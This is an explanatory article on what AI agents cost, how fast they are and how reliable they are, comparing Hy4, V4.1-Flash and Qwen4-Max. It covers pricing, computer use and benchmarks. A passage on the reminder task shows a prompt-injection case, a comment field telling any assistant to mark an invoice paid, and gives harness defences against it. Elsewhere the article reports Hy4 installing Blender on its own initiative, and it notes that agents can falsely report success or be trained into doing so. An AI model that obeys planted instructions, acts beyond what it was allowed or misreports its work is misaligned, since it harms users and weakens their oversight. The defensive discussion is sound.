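For the same tokens, Hy4 costs seven times as much as V4.1-Flash does off-peak, and Qwen4-Max costs almost 19 times as much. Tencent's discount would lower Hy4's cost to $0.42 if it applies to all three rates. If Alibaba charges 5 percent of the input price for cache hits instead of 10, Qwen4-Max's total falls to $1.50. All three are much cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would cost $6.80 at the September prices Franzen listed.

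The models' costs also break down differently. Output accounts for half the cost of using V4.1-Flash, while rereading the history accounts for an estimated two thirds of the cost of using Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek charges one fiftieth of its input price for a cache hit, compared with one twentieth for Hy4 and an estimated tenth for Qwen4-Max. Developers can therefore save the most on Qwen4-Max by keeping the history short, while the first place to look for savings on V4.1-Flash is the amount of output.

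Because DeepSeek discounts cached input so heavily, cache misses are relatively expensive. If the harness changes something near the start of the history, the provider can't use the cached version of anything after it and charges the full input price on the next call. Five such misses in the example would raise the off-peak cost of V4.1-Flash from $0.12 to about $0.19, an increase of about 60 percent. The same five misses would add only 30 percent to Qwen4-Max's bill, though the increase in dollars would be much larger.

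The fixed 100,000 tokens are a simplification, since the history of a real job grows unless the harness shortens it. Suppose the history starts empty and grows by 3,000 tokens per step (the 2,000 new tokens plus the 1,000 that the model writes). A job with 100 steps then costs $0.13 with V4.1-Flash off-peak, and one with 200 steps costs $0.36, or 2.7 times as much. With Qwen4-Max, the cost rises from $2.98 to $10.46, or 3.5 times as much. An agent that takes many unnecessary steps before finding a solution is therefore expensive with any of these models, but less so when the cached rate is low.

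Batch processing doesn't help much. Alibaba Cloud halves the price of batch calls, which suit work that can wait, but doesn't combine this discount with the one for caching. The job in the example would cost $7.88 with the batch discount, compared with $2.25 with caching. An agent also needs each reply before it can make the next call, so it can't submit a hundred steps at once.

Because V4.1-Flash has open weights, other companies also sell access to it, and comparing only their prices for new input and output can be misleading. The software company Merge compares the providers' prices on a documentation page also called *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The hosting company Baseten matches DeepSeek's peak rates for new input and output but charges $0.03 for cached input, five times DeepSeek's peak rate, so the example would cost $0.48 there, twice as much as with DeepSeek at peak hours. DeepInfra,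 which had a 30 percent promotion, would charge about $0.11 at any hour.

### Cheaper tokens and fewer tokens

Unlike in the example, models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. A company can make a task cheaper either by lowering its prices or by training its model to use fewer tokens. Alibaba did both with Qwen4-Max. TechNode reported that the average cost of a task on Alibaba's Work360 benchmark fell from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max, a reduction of 58 percent. Stan reported the same result in dollars, as a fall from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62 percent.

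The two percentages differ because Alibaba cut its dollar prices more than its yuan prices. Qwen3.8-Max cost $2.00 per million tokens of new input, $0.25 for cached input and $6.00 for output, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen4-Max's prices for new input and output are 25 percent lower in dollars but only 17 percent lower in yuan. Adjusted for these cuts, the cost per task has fallen by about half in both currencies. If the cached-input price had fallen by the same percentage as the other two, this would mean that Qwen4-Max uses about half as many tokens per task as its predecessor.

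However, Alibaba reports a token saving of only 24 to 35 percent on Work360. Even a 35 percent saving, combined with the lower yuan prices, would reduce the cost only to 14.40 yuan. A larger cut in the cached rate could account for the rest of the drop, because most of an agent's tokens are cached input. In that case, part of the apparent efficiency gain is a price cut, which Alibaba could reverse without changing the model.

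Hy4 flash, a smaller model than Hy4, has 224 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. On WorkIndex, Tencent's internal benchmark, a task cost one twentieth as much with Hy4 flash as with Hy4, and one eighth as much as with V4.1-Flash, according to *腾讯混元Hy4 flash发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 95% in the headline of TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) comes from the comparison with Hy4. By Tencent's figures, a task therefore cost about 2.5 times as much with Hy4 as with V4.1-Flash.

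Hy4 flash's prices per token are between one ninth and one fifteenth of Hy4's. Lower prices alone could make a task at most 15 times cheaper, and only if all its tokens were cached input. For a task to be 20 times cheaper, Hy4 flash must also have used fewer tokens or read a larger share of them from the cache.

The comparison with DeepSeek is more surprising, because V4.1-Flash's rates are at most 4.3 times those of Hy4 flash, even at peak hours, yet its tasks cost eight times as much. Either V4.1-Flash used nearly twice as many tokens in Tencent's test, or much less of its input came from the cache. The figures also imply that a task cost 2.5 times as much with Hy4 as with V4.1-Flash, compared with 3.5 times at peak and seven times off-peak in the example with equal token counts. If Tencent used Hy4's full list price, V4.1-Flash lost some of its price advantage by using more tokens. Tencent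 chose the tasks and ran the test on a competitor's model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Hy4 flash is also a weaker model, so it saves money only on jobs it can finish. EconoTimes reported that in one test of automated tasks, it scored 52.2 points and cost 0.038 yuan per task, while Hy4 scored 56.2 and cost about 24 times as much. The gap in scores was much wider on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Hy4 flash scored 19.2 and Hy4 scored 44.4. Tencent recommends Hy4 flash for searches, documents, slides and computer use, and Hy4 for long software projects.

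The Work360 and WorkIndex results can't show whether Hy4 or Qwen4-Max is cheaper, because the tasks may have little in common. Qwen4-Max cost an average of 11.16 yuan, while Hy4 cost 1.714 yuan for a slide-making task in Tencent's tests. A fair comparison would need the same tasks, harness and definition of success.

Artificial Analysis's comparisons of other models show how much token use matters. On 30 September, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Google's model at its high reasoning setting with GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting. Both scored 53 on the firm's general index. Gemini wrote 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000, but Gemini cost less, at $1.99 per task against $3.26, because Google was offering a 50 percent discount. Without the discount, which had no announced end date, Gemini would have cost more than GPT-6 Astra, at $3.98 per task. A buyer comparing Hy4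 at half price with its rivals should also expect the result to depend on the discount.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, DeepSeek's 1017 revision was among the leading models whose weights were already available. It reached that position at its "max" setting, which allows the most reasoning, so a developer who chooses a lower setting to save tokens may not get the same quality.

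In a July 2026 VentureBeat survey of 170 enterprises, which Franzen cited, only 47 percent said they rigorously tracked what their AI computing cost and what they gained from it.

### How long a task takes

The duration of a task is also a sum over its steps:

time = Σ (r + o/v + t)

Each step takes r + o/v + t seconds. Here r is the time before the model starts writing, including any wait for a free server and the time to read new input. The model then writes o tokens at v tokens per second, and the tools take t seconds. If r is 2 seconds, o is 1,000 tokens, v is 100 tokens per second and t is 5 seconds, a job with 100 steps takes 1,700 seconds, or about 28 minutes. These values are illustrative, not measurements of the three models.

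In this case, writing takes up 1,000 of the 1,700 seconds. A model that writes twice as fast would finish in 20 minutes. A model that writes half as many tokens at the original speed would also finish in 20 minutes, and it would cost less. Halving the number of steps would save the most time, because it also halves the reading and the waiting for tools. But if one tool call starts a test program that runs for an hour, none of these improvements will make much difference.

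DeepSeek says the 1017 revision writes shorter output and finishes tasks sooner, which fits this arithmetic. If it wrote a fifth less in the example, the job would take 12 percent less time and cost 10 percent less at off-peak rates. The model would also have slightly less text to reread in later steps.

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* describes a model released in December 2026 that writes 146 tokens per second and costs $0.80 per million input tokens, against a median of $2.00 for comparable models. It took 16.9 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9, mainly because it wrote 143 million tokens across the tests, about twice the median of 71.1 million. V4.1-Flash could also be slow for this reason. Its small number of active parameters makes each token quick to compute, but unnecessary tokens would still lengthen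 the task.

Token use could also explain why Hy4 finished the 3D-engine task 28 minutes faster than Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 100 tokens per second, a model that writes 168,000 fewer tokens would finish 28 minutes sooner.

Crowding on the server can affect how long a task takes more than anything else, so a provider's speed at quiet times may be a poor guide to its speed at busy times. In the server experiment with a modified V4.1-Flash, the median waits would add 19 minutes to a 100-step task with a shared cache and more than nine hours without one. The experiment deliberately put the server under heavy load, but shortages also occur in ordinary use. EconoTimes reported on 7 November that Tencent had increased its capacity for Hy4 tenfold, but that restrictions at busy times might continue.

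An agent's speed matters more when someone is waiting for it. If a job can run overnight, a developer can use V4.1-Flash at off-peak hours and ignore the delay. When a person has to watch the agent, token prices matter much less. At $30 an hour, the $2.13 that V4.1-Flash saves over Qwen4-Max in the example pays for just over four minutes of work. If V4.1-Flash needs five more minutes of someone's attention, because it is slower or its result needs correcting, it costs more overall.

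## Operating a computer through its screen

Clicking through a program usually takes an agent more steps than running a command, and every step adds a screenshot to the history. Agents still need the screen when they can't control a program any other way, or when they have to check how something looks.

### From screenshot to click

Suppose the agent from the invoice example now has to send a reminder to each customer who hasn't paid. The company's old accounting program has only windows and menus, so the agent works like this:

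1. The harness takes a screenshot, often shrinks it, and sends it to the model with the history.
2. The model identifies what is on the screen, such as a list of customers, a search box and a "Send reminder" button.
3. The model chooses one action and returns it as a tool call, for example a click 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top.
4. The harness converts that position to the coordinates of the real screen and passes the click to the operating system, as if it came from a mouse.
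5. The harness waits for the program to react and takes another screenshot. The model checks whether the right window opened, then chooses the next action.

*实测腾讯Hy4* ("Testing Tencent's Hy4", 2026), by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes the same cycle. Hy4 looks at the screen and finds the buttons and menus. It then clicks, scrolls or types, and chooses its next step based on what changes.

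To identify things in step 2, a model needs a vision encoder, a network that typically divides a picture into small squares and turns each into a representation the language model can process alongside text. Recognising a button isn't enough, because the model also has to locate it precisely. The conversion in step 4 magnifies any error:

x_screen = x_picture · (W_screen / W_picture)

W is the width in pixels, and the same rule applies to the height. If the harness halves a screenshot's width and height, a menu entry 24 pixels high becomes 12 pixels high in the picture. A click aimed at its centre misses if the model is off by more than six pixels vertically. The model can zoom in on part of the screen, but that takes another call.

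Some harnesses also send the accessibility tree, a list of windows, buttons and text fields that the operating system keeps for screen readers. In a browser, the harness can read the page's elements directly. The model can then name a button, and the harness finds its position. This works only if the program describes its controls properly. The drawing area of a design program, for instance, may appear in the list as a single blank surface.

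Screenshots make the history grow quickly. Suppose each one takes 1,500 tokens, the model writes 100 tokens per action, and a job needs 3,000 tokens of instructions and 100 actions. The model then receives about 8.4 million input tokens in total. At the prices in the previous section, the job would cost about 5 cents with V4.1-Flash off-peak, 50 cents with Hy4 and $1.50 with Qwen4-Max, assuming all three use the same number of tokens per screenshot. A harness can delete old screenshots, which the agent seldom needs again. But each deletion causes a cache miss, so it's cheaper to delete many at once than one at every step.

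### Clicks, commands and API calls

If the accounting program had an API, the agent could skip the screen. Suppose it has to remind 200 customers, and each reminder takes four actions: search, open, click and confirm. At four seconds per action, the agent needs 53 minutes. With an API, it could write a short script in about ten seconds and send all 200 reminders within another minute. For a single reminder, though, the four actions take 16 seconds, and the agent might spend longer than that reading the API's documentation.

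An API is usually also the safest option. The company can issue a key that only allows the agent to send reminders, and the API can reject an invalid request with a clear error message. An agent that clicks through the screen has all the rights of the logged-in user, and the accounting program can't distinguish its clicks from a person's.

Shell commands are fast, but a mistaken one can delete a whole folder without a confirmation prompt. An agent with shell access may also do things nobody asked for. In *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* ("How is Tencent's Hy4 doing at its job at the Tongfu Inn?"), the Chinese technology column 数智奔流 (2026) asked Hy4 to build a scene in the 3D program Blender. The computer didn't have Blender installed, so Hy4 downloaded a portable copy and carried on. That was helpful in a test, but many companies wouldn't want an agent to install software on its own initiative.

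Working through the screen has some safety advantages over using the shell. The program's own warnings and undo function still work, and a person can watch the agent and stop it. For an action that is hard to reverse, a slow agent that has to get past a confirmation window may be safer than a script that repeats a mistake 200 times in a minute.

Good agents therefore need to choose between these methods. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) argued in *OSWorld-MCP* that earlier tests of computer use had mainly measured clicking and largely overlooked tool calls. Their benchmark builds on the OSWorld tests described below and covers both clicking and tool calls. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to offer tools to a model.

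The engine test by 雷峰网 shows how the methods can complement each other. Hy4 had to build a web page with an interactive 3D engine for teaching and check it in a browser. It found that a legend covered the crankshaft and a hint covered a cylinder's number, which are hard faults to spot in code, and it changed the layout. Hy4 also wrote a script to check the buttons, sliders and cylinder timing. The page passed all 55 checks, though this is weaker evidence than passing checks written by someone else.

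In the same test, Hy4 finished 28 minutes faster than Kimi K3.1 Pro even though it wrote more, about 133,000 tokens against about 47,000. Hy4 made only slightly fewer calls to the model, 97 against 106, so faster writing or shorter waits for the server probably explain most of the difference in time.

### What Tencent added to Hy4

The finished Hy4 has a vision encoder, which the text-only August preview lacked. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card, gives the encoder's size as 1.23 billion parameters. That is less than 0.2 percent of the size of the backbone, but the backbone does much of the interpretation of the picture, so the small encoder isn't necessarily a weakness.

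Hy4 can interpret charts and documents and reason across several images, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026). Tencent also gave two harder examples, repeated by 数智奔流, in which Hy4 found a roof component about two metres across in a 2.8-billion-pixel aerial photograph and assembled a 900-piece puzzle of a Monet painting. The photograph would fill 2,800 images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so the model presumably searched a reduced version first and then enlarged promising areas. This method fits Tencent's statement that Hy4 combines vision with reasoning and tool calls. An agent can use the same method to read small print on a crowded screen.

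For computer use, Tencent trained Hy4 specifically on Blender and on CAD, the software engineers and architects use for technical drawings. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式版亮相* (2026) also lists the game engines Unreal, Unity and Godot. According to 数智奔流, the model team and Tencent Cloud built sandboxes, isolated computers on which mistakes do no harm, and installed several hundred applications for Hy4 to practise on repeatedly. This kind of training typically lets a model attempt a task many times and reinforces the actions that led to success. The accounts don't include how many tasks Hy4 practised or how much of the practice involved clicking.

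Tencent uses "computer use" for both graphical programs and the command line. When 爱范儿 asked Hy4 to model a garden city based on Singapore, the agent identified the installed version of Blender and then controlled the program through scripts. Scripting is a sensible way to use Blender, but this test doesn't show that Hy4 can use Blender's menus.

The browser demonstration by 雷峰网 is better evidence of screen skills. Hy4 and WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, pressed play and pause, changed the speed, stepped the engine forward by half a turn, switched to a cutaway view and highlighted one cylinder. But the page was fairly simple and Hy4 had built it, so the test was much easier than one with an unfamiliar program.

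In the Blender test by 数智奔流, Hy4 rebuilt the interior of an inn from one photograph in half an hour. It got the beams, gallery and lanterns broadly right but got some shapes and details wrong. It straightened a staircase that had a bend and gave all the lattice windows the same pattern. When the testers asked it to move the counter to the left, it moved the counter without displacing the other main parts of the room.

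### Vision in V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max

V4.1-Flash has native vision, meaning DeepSeek trained it on images and text together. Its training data includes recordings of computer use, which are more relevant than ordinary pictures because they can teach a model what people do in response to a particular screen. The recordings don't show how often V4.1-Flash completes a task, and neither does DeepSeek's claim that the 1017 revision improved visual understanding, because a model can describe a screenshot correctly and still click in the wrong place.

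Alibaba promoted Qwen4-Max Preview for 3D modelling, web design, professional office work and operating software, according to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026), which reported no score for any of them. The preview accepts video, which can be useful for demonstrating tasks. Hy4 also accepts video, and 爱范儿 gave it a recording of a popular mobile game and got a simple playable copy in half an hour. But understanding a video of a program doesn't prove that a model can operate it, because a live program, unlike a recording, reacts to mistakes.

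Qwen4-Max's predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, appears to have scored 86.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified, the best-known test of computer use. The score comes from the leaderboard site Steel.dev, whose notes indicate that the model was the August version. The site marks the entry as medium confidence. The Qwen3.8 weights that Alibaba published accept only text, so developers who download them don't get the vision that the test requires. Alibaba changed the architecture for Qwen4-Max, so the older score can't replace a new test, though a successor would normally be expected to do about as well or better.

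### How the benchmarks work

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents an updated version of the group's OSWorld benchmark, which appeared in April 2024. The agent gets a working computer with a browser, files and office programs, and an instruction such as entering the purchases from a folder of receipts in a spreadsheet. When it has finished, a program checks the result, for example whether the right amounts are in the right cells. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass.

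The OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks. According to its project page, testers may leave out eight that need manual setup, leaving 361. The project's team runs models under uniform settings, so its official results are easier to compare than those companies report for their own models.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces those official results as of 7 August. The agent Intelligence-Indeed led with 90.2 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent with at most 100 steps per task, in a category where agents can't use the accessibility tree or act through code. The human baseline is 72.4 percent, according to the AI news site gentic.news.

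| Tested on OSWorld-Verified | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August version (medium confidence) | 86.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| Human baseline | 72.4% |
| UI-Mate-9B | 66.2% |

The difference between Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Fable 5 is too small to be meaningful. With 361 tasks and a success rate of 86 percent, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.86 × 0.14 / 361). The two results may also come from different harnesses. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview's earlier score of 79.6 percent with a result from a revised harness.

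The August ranking predates Hy4, V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max, so it includes none of them. Tencent introduced computer use in its November press release without a score, although it gave figures for office work, finance and game development. It reported a 96.15 percent pass rate for office work in WorkBuddy. That figure covers tasks such as preparing documents, which an agent can often do with files and commands, so it doesn't measure how well Hy4 operates a screen.

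Tencent has a separate, much smaller model for computer use, *UI-Mate-9B*. Its model card reports a score of 66.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below the human baseline. The result shows that Tencent has relevant expertise, but UI-Mate has its own harness and its score doesn't carry over to Hy4. Commentators who credit Hy4 with the best computer use of the three need stronger evidence than these figures and demonstrations. The score for Qwen3.8-Max makes Alibaba look like a serious competitor.

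Most tasks in OSWorld are short, so an agent that scores above the human baseline may still be unable to take over a day's office work. XLANG Lab's newer benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 longer tasks in desktop and web programs. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for each, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by the research group Epoch AI.

OSWorld 2.0 checks each task at many points, which carry different weights. It reports both the average share of checkpoints an agent passes and the percentage of tasks it completes in full. An agent that passed nine out of ten equally weighted checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 90 percent but would complete none of the tasks. A partial score might be informative for the reminders, since 180 correct reminders out of 200 are still useful. Only full completion counts for a bank transfer, because a transfer with the wrong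 account number is not useful even if every other detail is right.

### Where the reminder task can fail

An agent asked to remind the customer on row 52 of the list could read everything on the screen correctly and still contact the wrong one. 数智奔流 found a similar error when it gave Hy4 a cluttered picture of the inn and asked for a numbered inventory. Hy4 labelled a copper bell 52 and a vine 53 in the picture, but its table listed 52 as a hanging ornament and 53 as a bell. It had identified the bell but given it the wrong number in the table.

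In the accounting program, the same slip would send the reminder to a customer who has already paid. The next screenshot would show "Reminder sent", so a model that checks only for that message would count the step as a success. To prevent the error, the agent should open the customer's record and compare the name and invoice number with its list before it clicks. An undetected mistake can also mislead the agent in later steps.

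Even if the model reads the screen perfectly, it can click in the wrong place because the layout can change after the screenshot is taken. If a banner appears and pushes a list of customers down by one row, the click lands on the customer above the intended one. In the demonstration by 雷峰网, the browser window changed size, and a click by coordinates missed its button. The agent recovered by clicking on the page element instead, which requires the accessibility tree or the page's code. In a program that offers neither, the agent has to take a new screenshot and try again, which is safe only if the first click did no harm.

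The hardest failure to prevent is prompt injection, in which the agent follows a hostile instruction that someone has placed on the screen. A customer who owes money might write in a comment field that any assistant reading the record should mark the invoice as paid. The model receives this text in the same input as the user's request and has no fully reliable way to distinguish information from instructions. The text can also be part of an image, where a filter that reads only the page's code won't find it, and it can be so small or pale that a person watching the agent overlooks it.

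High scores on OSWorld don't show that a model can resist such instructions, because the benchmark measures whether agents complete ordinary tasks. The harness has to limit the damage. It can run the agent under an account that may send reminders but can't change invoices, block websites that the job doesn't need, and ask the user to approve any payment or deletion. Approvals take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so they are best reserved for actions that are hard to undo.

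## Reliability over many steps

A reliable agent completes a task correctly every time it comes up, as the invoice agent would need to do if it ran every Friday. It also doesn't call tools that don't exist or report success when the work is unfinished. An average score may not show how consistent a model is. A model that passes 70 percent of a benchmark's tasks might pass the same ones every time, so its user soon learns which jobs to give it. Or it might pass each task on seven attempts out of ten, so someone has to check every result.

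Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures agents' consistency between runs, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how well an agent copes with disturbances, such as a reworded request or a failed tool. Predictability is whether a user can tell in advance where the agent will fail, and safety is whether it stays within the limits imposed on it. The researchers tested 15 agents on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A new model's higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that it is more reliable.

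### How errors accumulate

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job with n steps succeeds with this probability:

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right would fail almost two thirds of 100-step jobs. The table also shows why short tests can mislead. Over 20 steps, the job success rates of models with 98 and 99 percent success per step are 15 percentage points apart, which a user might not notice. Over 100 steps, the better model succeeds almost three times as often.

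In practice, however, errors cluster in difficult jobs instead of occurring independently. If a model makes no mistakes in half of its jobs and gets 98 percent of the steps right in the other half, it still averages 99 percent per step, but it completes 57 percent of 100-step jobs, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. Errors can also cause more errors. An agent that copies a customer number wrongly at step 5 will probably reuse the wrong number at step 50, because it is now part of the history.

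Checking and recovery change the calculation more. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, the formula becomes:

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and repairs half of its errors completes 61 percent of 100-step jobs. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, it completes 90 percent, the same as a model that makes a tenth as many errors and never checks its work. However, checking takes extra steps, and a mistaken check can lead the agent to change something that was right.

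An agent can repair only the errors it detects. A mistyped command produces an error message at once, but a reminder sent to the wrong customer looks like a success. To catch that kind of error, the agent has to compare its work with an independent source, for example by checking its total for unpaid invoices against the total in the accounting program. Tests that the model writes itself are less useful, because a model that has misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the test. The agent also has to check any irreversible action before taking it.

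### How Agent Arena works

Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for its users, launched Agent Arena in June 2026. The tasks are whatever work people bring to the site. Arena assigns each session a model at random without revealing which one it is. The model can search the web, write files and run commands in a sandbox.

The random assignment makes the comparison fairer because each model gets a similar mix of jobs over thousands of sessions. If users chose the models themselves, they might save their hardest jobs for the model with the best reputation, which would make it seem less reliable than it is.

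In its original description of the method, Arena listed five signals that it extracts from the record of each session:

| Signal | What Arena looks for |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | whether the user's final click on a task is "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | whether explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints |
| Steerability | whether the model fixes a problem to the user's satisfaction after a correction |
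| Bash recovery | how many commands the model needs to get back on track after an error it caused |
| Tool hallucination | whether the model calls a tool that doesn't exist |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse the outcome is with a particular model than with the average model in the ranking. The average of these differences is the model's "net improvement":

net improvement = average over all signals of (result with this model − result with the average model)

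A hypothetical model might be 10 points above average on confirmed success, 8 on praise, 5 on steerability, 2 on bash recovery and 0.5 on tool hallucination. Its net improvement would be 5.1 percent. That wouldn't mean it completed 5.1 percent of its tasks, or even 5.1 percent more tasks than the average model.

On 18 November, Arena renamed the index's confirmed success signal "task completion" and stopped counting tool hallucination, so the index now averages four signals. Results from before and after that date aren't quite comparable.

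The method has some weaknesses as a test of reliability. Users can approve work that contains an error they haven't noticed, especially if the model falsely reports success. Arena may also switch models in the middle of a session if a response seems likely to break it, which could keep some of the worst failures out of the scores. Most of the jobs are also fairly short. In one week that Arena analysed, the average session had about 16.5 tool calls, and only about 3,400 of 128,244 sessions had very long chains of them. A model that succeeds at 98 percent of steps would complete about 72 percent of 16-step jobs, and one that succeeds at 99 percent would complete about 85 percent. The ranking therefore probably understates how far apart the models would be over 100 steps.

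### Agent Arena's results

DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) ("DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tops Agent Arena's open models"), a short Chinese news item labelled as AI-generated, gives the most detailed figures for DeepSeek's 1017 revision. At its "max" effort setting, the revision had a net improvement of 5.13 percent, based on 7,498 real sessions. It ranked 11th overall and first among open models, which it also led on four of the five signals.

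Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* confirms the 5.13 percent for DeepSeek's model. That is clearly better than average but far behind leaders such as Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 15.15 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol at 13.72 percent. DeepSeek's model led another open model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, by only 1.39 points. As a rough guide, a yes-or-no signal recorded once in each of 7,498 sessions has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, and MiMo's result has its own margin, so the order of the two is uncertain.

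The fifth signal is tool hallucination, for which DoNews gives a "rate" of 0.48 percent, the seventh-best result overall. Arena scores each signal as a difference from the average model, so the figure probably means that the 1017 revision invented tools in 0.48 percentage points fewer tasks than average, not that it invented them in 0.48 percent of tasks.

Even if 0.48 percent is the raw rate, the danger is small. In the week that Arena analysed, agents made about 2 million tool calls in 160,480 tasks, or about 12.5 per task. A job with 100 calls is about as long as eight of those tasks, so it would have a 4 percent chance of containing an invented call. These errors are also among the easiest to repair, because the harness can check each call against the list of available tools, reject an invented one and prompt the model to choose another. A call to a real tool with the wrong customer's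 number is much more dangerous, and this signal doesn't count it.

Net improvement also can't be compared between dates, because the average changes whenever a model joins or leaves the ranking. On 13 August, Arena (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor of Qwen4-Max, a net improvement of 7.61 percent. That is higher than DeepSeek's 5.13 percent in October, but Qwen's competition was weaker, with the best model in August only 12.19 percent above average.

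Arena's *Coding Index* (22 November 2026) includes models from all three companies. It ranks 69 models using the four newer signals and about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points. Hy4 scored 1,203, outside the top 15, and the 1017 revision scored 1,127. Qwen4-Max came 21st at its "xHigh" effort setting, so the 14th place sometimes reported for it doesn't come from this ranking, though it may come from another Arena list.

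Hy4's lead of 76 points over the 1017 revision is substantial, but a change of effort setting can make as much difference. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 85 points lower at medium (1,190) than at its maximum setting (1,275), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also lost 85 points between "max" and "high". The 1017 revision was already at its maximum, so lowering its setting to save money would probably widen the gap to Hy4. Both are reasonable choices for users with a limited budget, since Arena found no model that scored higher than either of them for less money per task.

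The index covers only coding work, where an agent can run its program and see whether it fails. Hy4's lead over the 1017 revision might not extend to office work, where errors are often harder to see.

### DeepSWE and long programming jobs

DeepSWE tests whether an agent can finish a long software task alone, which Arena's shorter sessions mostly don't cover. The startup Datacurve released it in 2026. VentureBeat reported that the leading models' scores on an existing test, SWE-Bench Pro, were then so close that buyers could hardly tell the models apart. On DeepSWE's first version, GPT-5.5 led with 70 percent, 16 points ahead of the next model.

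The benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* lists the programming languages as TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. A task runs like this:

1. The agent receives instructions and a copy of the project in an isolated container with no internet access.
2. It reads the code, makes changes and runs whatever tests it likes, without help from a person.
3. It commits its work, which means it saves a definite version of the code.
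4. A hand-written program tests whether the new code behaves as the instructions require. The agent can solve the problem in any way that produces the right behaviour.

According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The main score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed when a model goes through the whole set four times. The leaderboard also records pass@4, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in four attempts. Both models from the start of this section would have a pass@1 of 70 percent, but the consistent one would have a pass@4 of 70 percent and the erratic one about 99 percent. A wide gap between the two scores should therefore concern anyone who can run a job only once.

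Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) keeps the tasks but runs the final test in a clean environment that contains only the committed code, so other changes the agent made on its machine can no longer affect the result. Datacurve also removed tests that sometimes failed without a valid reason. The models' pass rates and ranking stayed close to those in the first version.

The Next Web reported that V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 percent on v1.1 in DeepSeek's launch figures, compared with 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If DeepSeek ran each of the 113 tasks four times, as the public leaderboard does, V4.1-Flash's lead over Claude Opus 5 amounts to one successful attempt out of 452. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score around 74 percent is about four points. The result supports a claim that V4.1-Flash was level with its rivals on this test, but not that it was ahead.

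The test conditions also favoured DeepSeek. According to its model card, which DeepInfra reproduces, V4.1-Flash ran in the "Minimal" mode of DeepSeek's own harness, with a context window of one million tokens and the maximum reasoning effort, 100 on a scale from 1 to 100. The public leaderboard uses a different harness, mini-swe-agent, so the 74.2 percent shouldn't be ranked with the scores there. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects scores from several sources, likewise warns that a score should be kept together with the harness and evaluator that produced it. The highest score it lists, 79.0 percent for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, comes from Meta and has no harness recorded.

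The harness may affect cost more than success. Arena (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. DeepSeek's harness wasn't one of the three tested, so its effect on the 74.2 percent is still unknown.

### Training for reliability

DeepSeek attributes the results of V4.1-Flash to new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. For an agent, the score usually comes at the end of the job, for example when a project passes its tests.

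Reinforcement learning can improve a model's recovery from mistakes as well as its accuracy. A model that only imitates finished human work sees few mistakes, because people usually remove them before publishing. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes and earns a reward if it still reaches the goal, so it learns what to do after a command fails or a plan proves wrong. But if the checker that scores the model accepts a convincing report of success in place of finished work, training will encourage false reports.

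DeepSeek's older V4-Flash shows that further training can greatly improve a model. Its preview scored 7.3 percent on DeepSWE. The version of 31 July scored 54.4 percent, according to DeepSeek figures published by NVIDIA. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model again but left its architecture unchanged, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains. The larger V4-Pro preview scored only 12.8 percent, so the V4-Flash preview's smaller size does not explain its low score.

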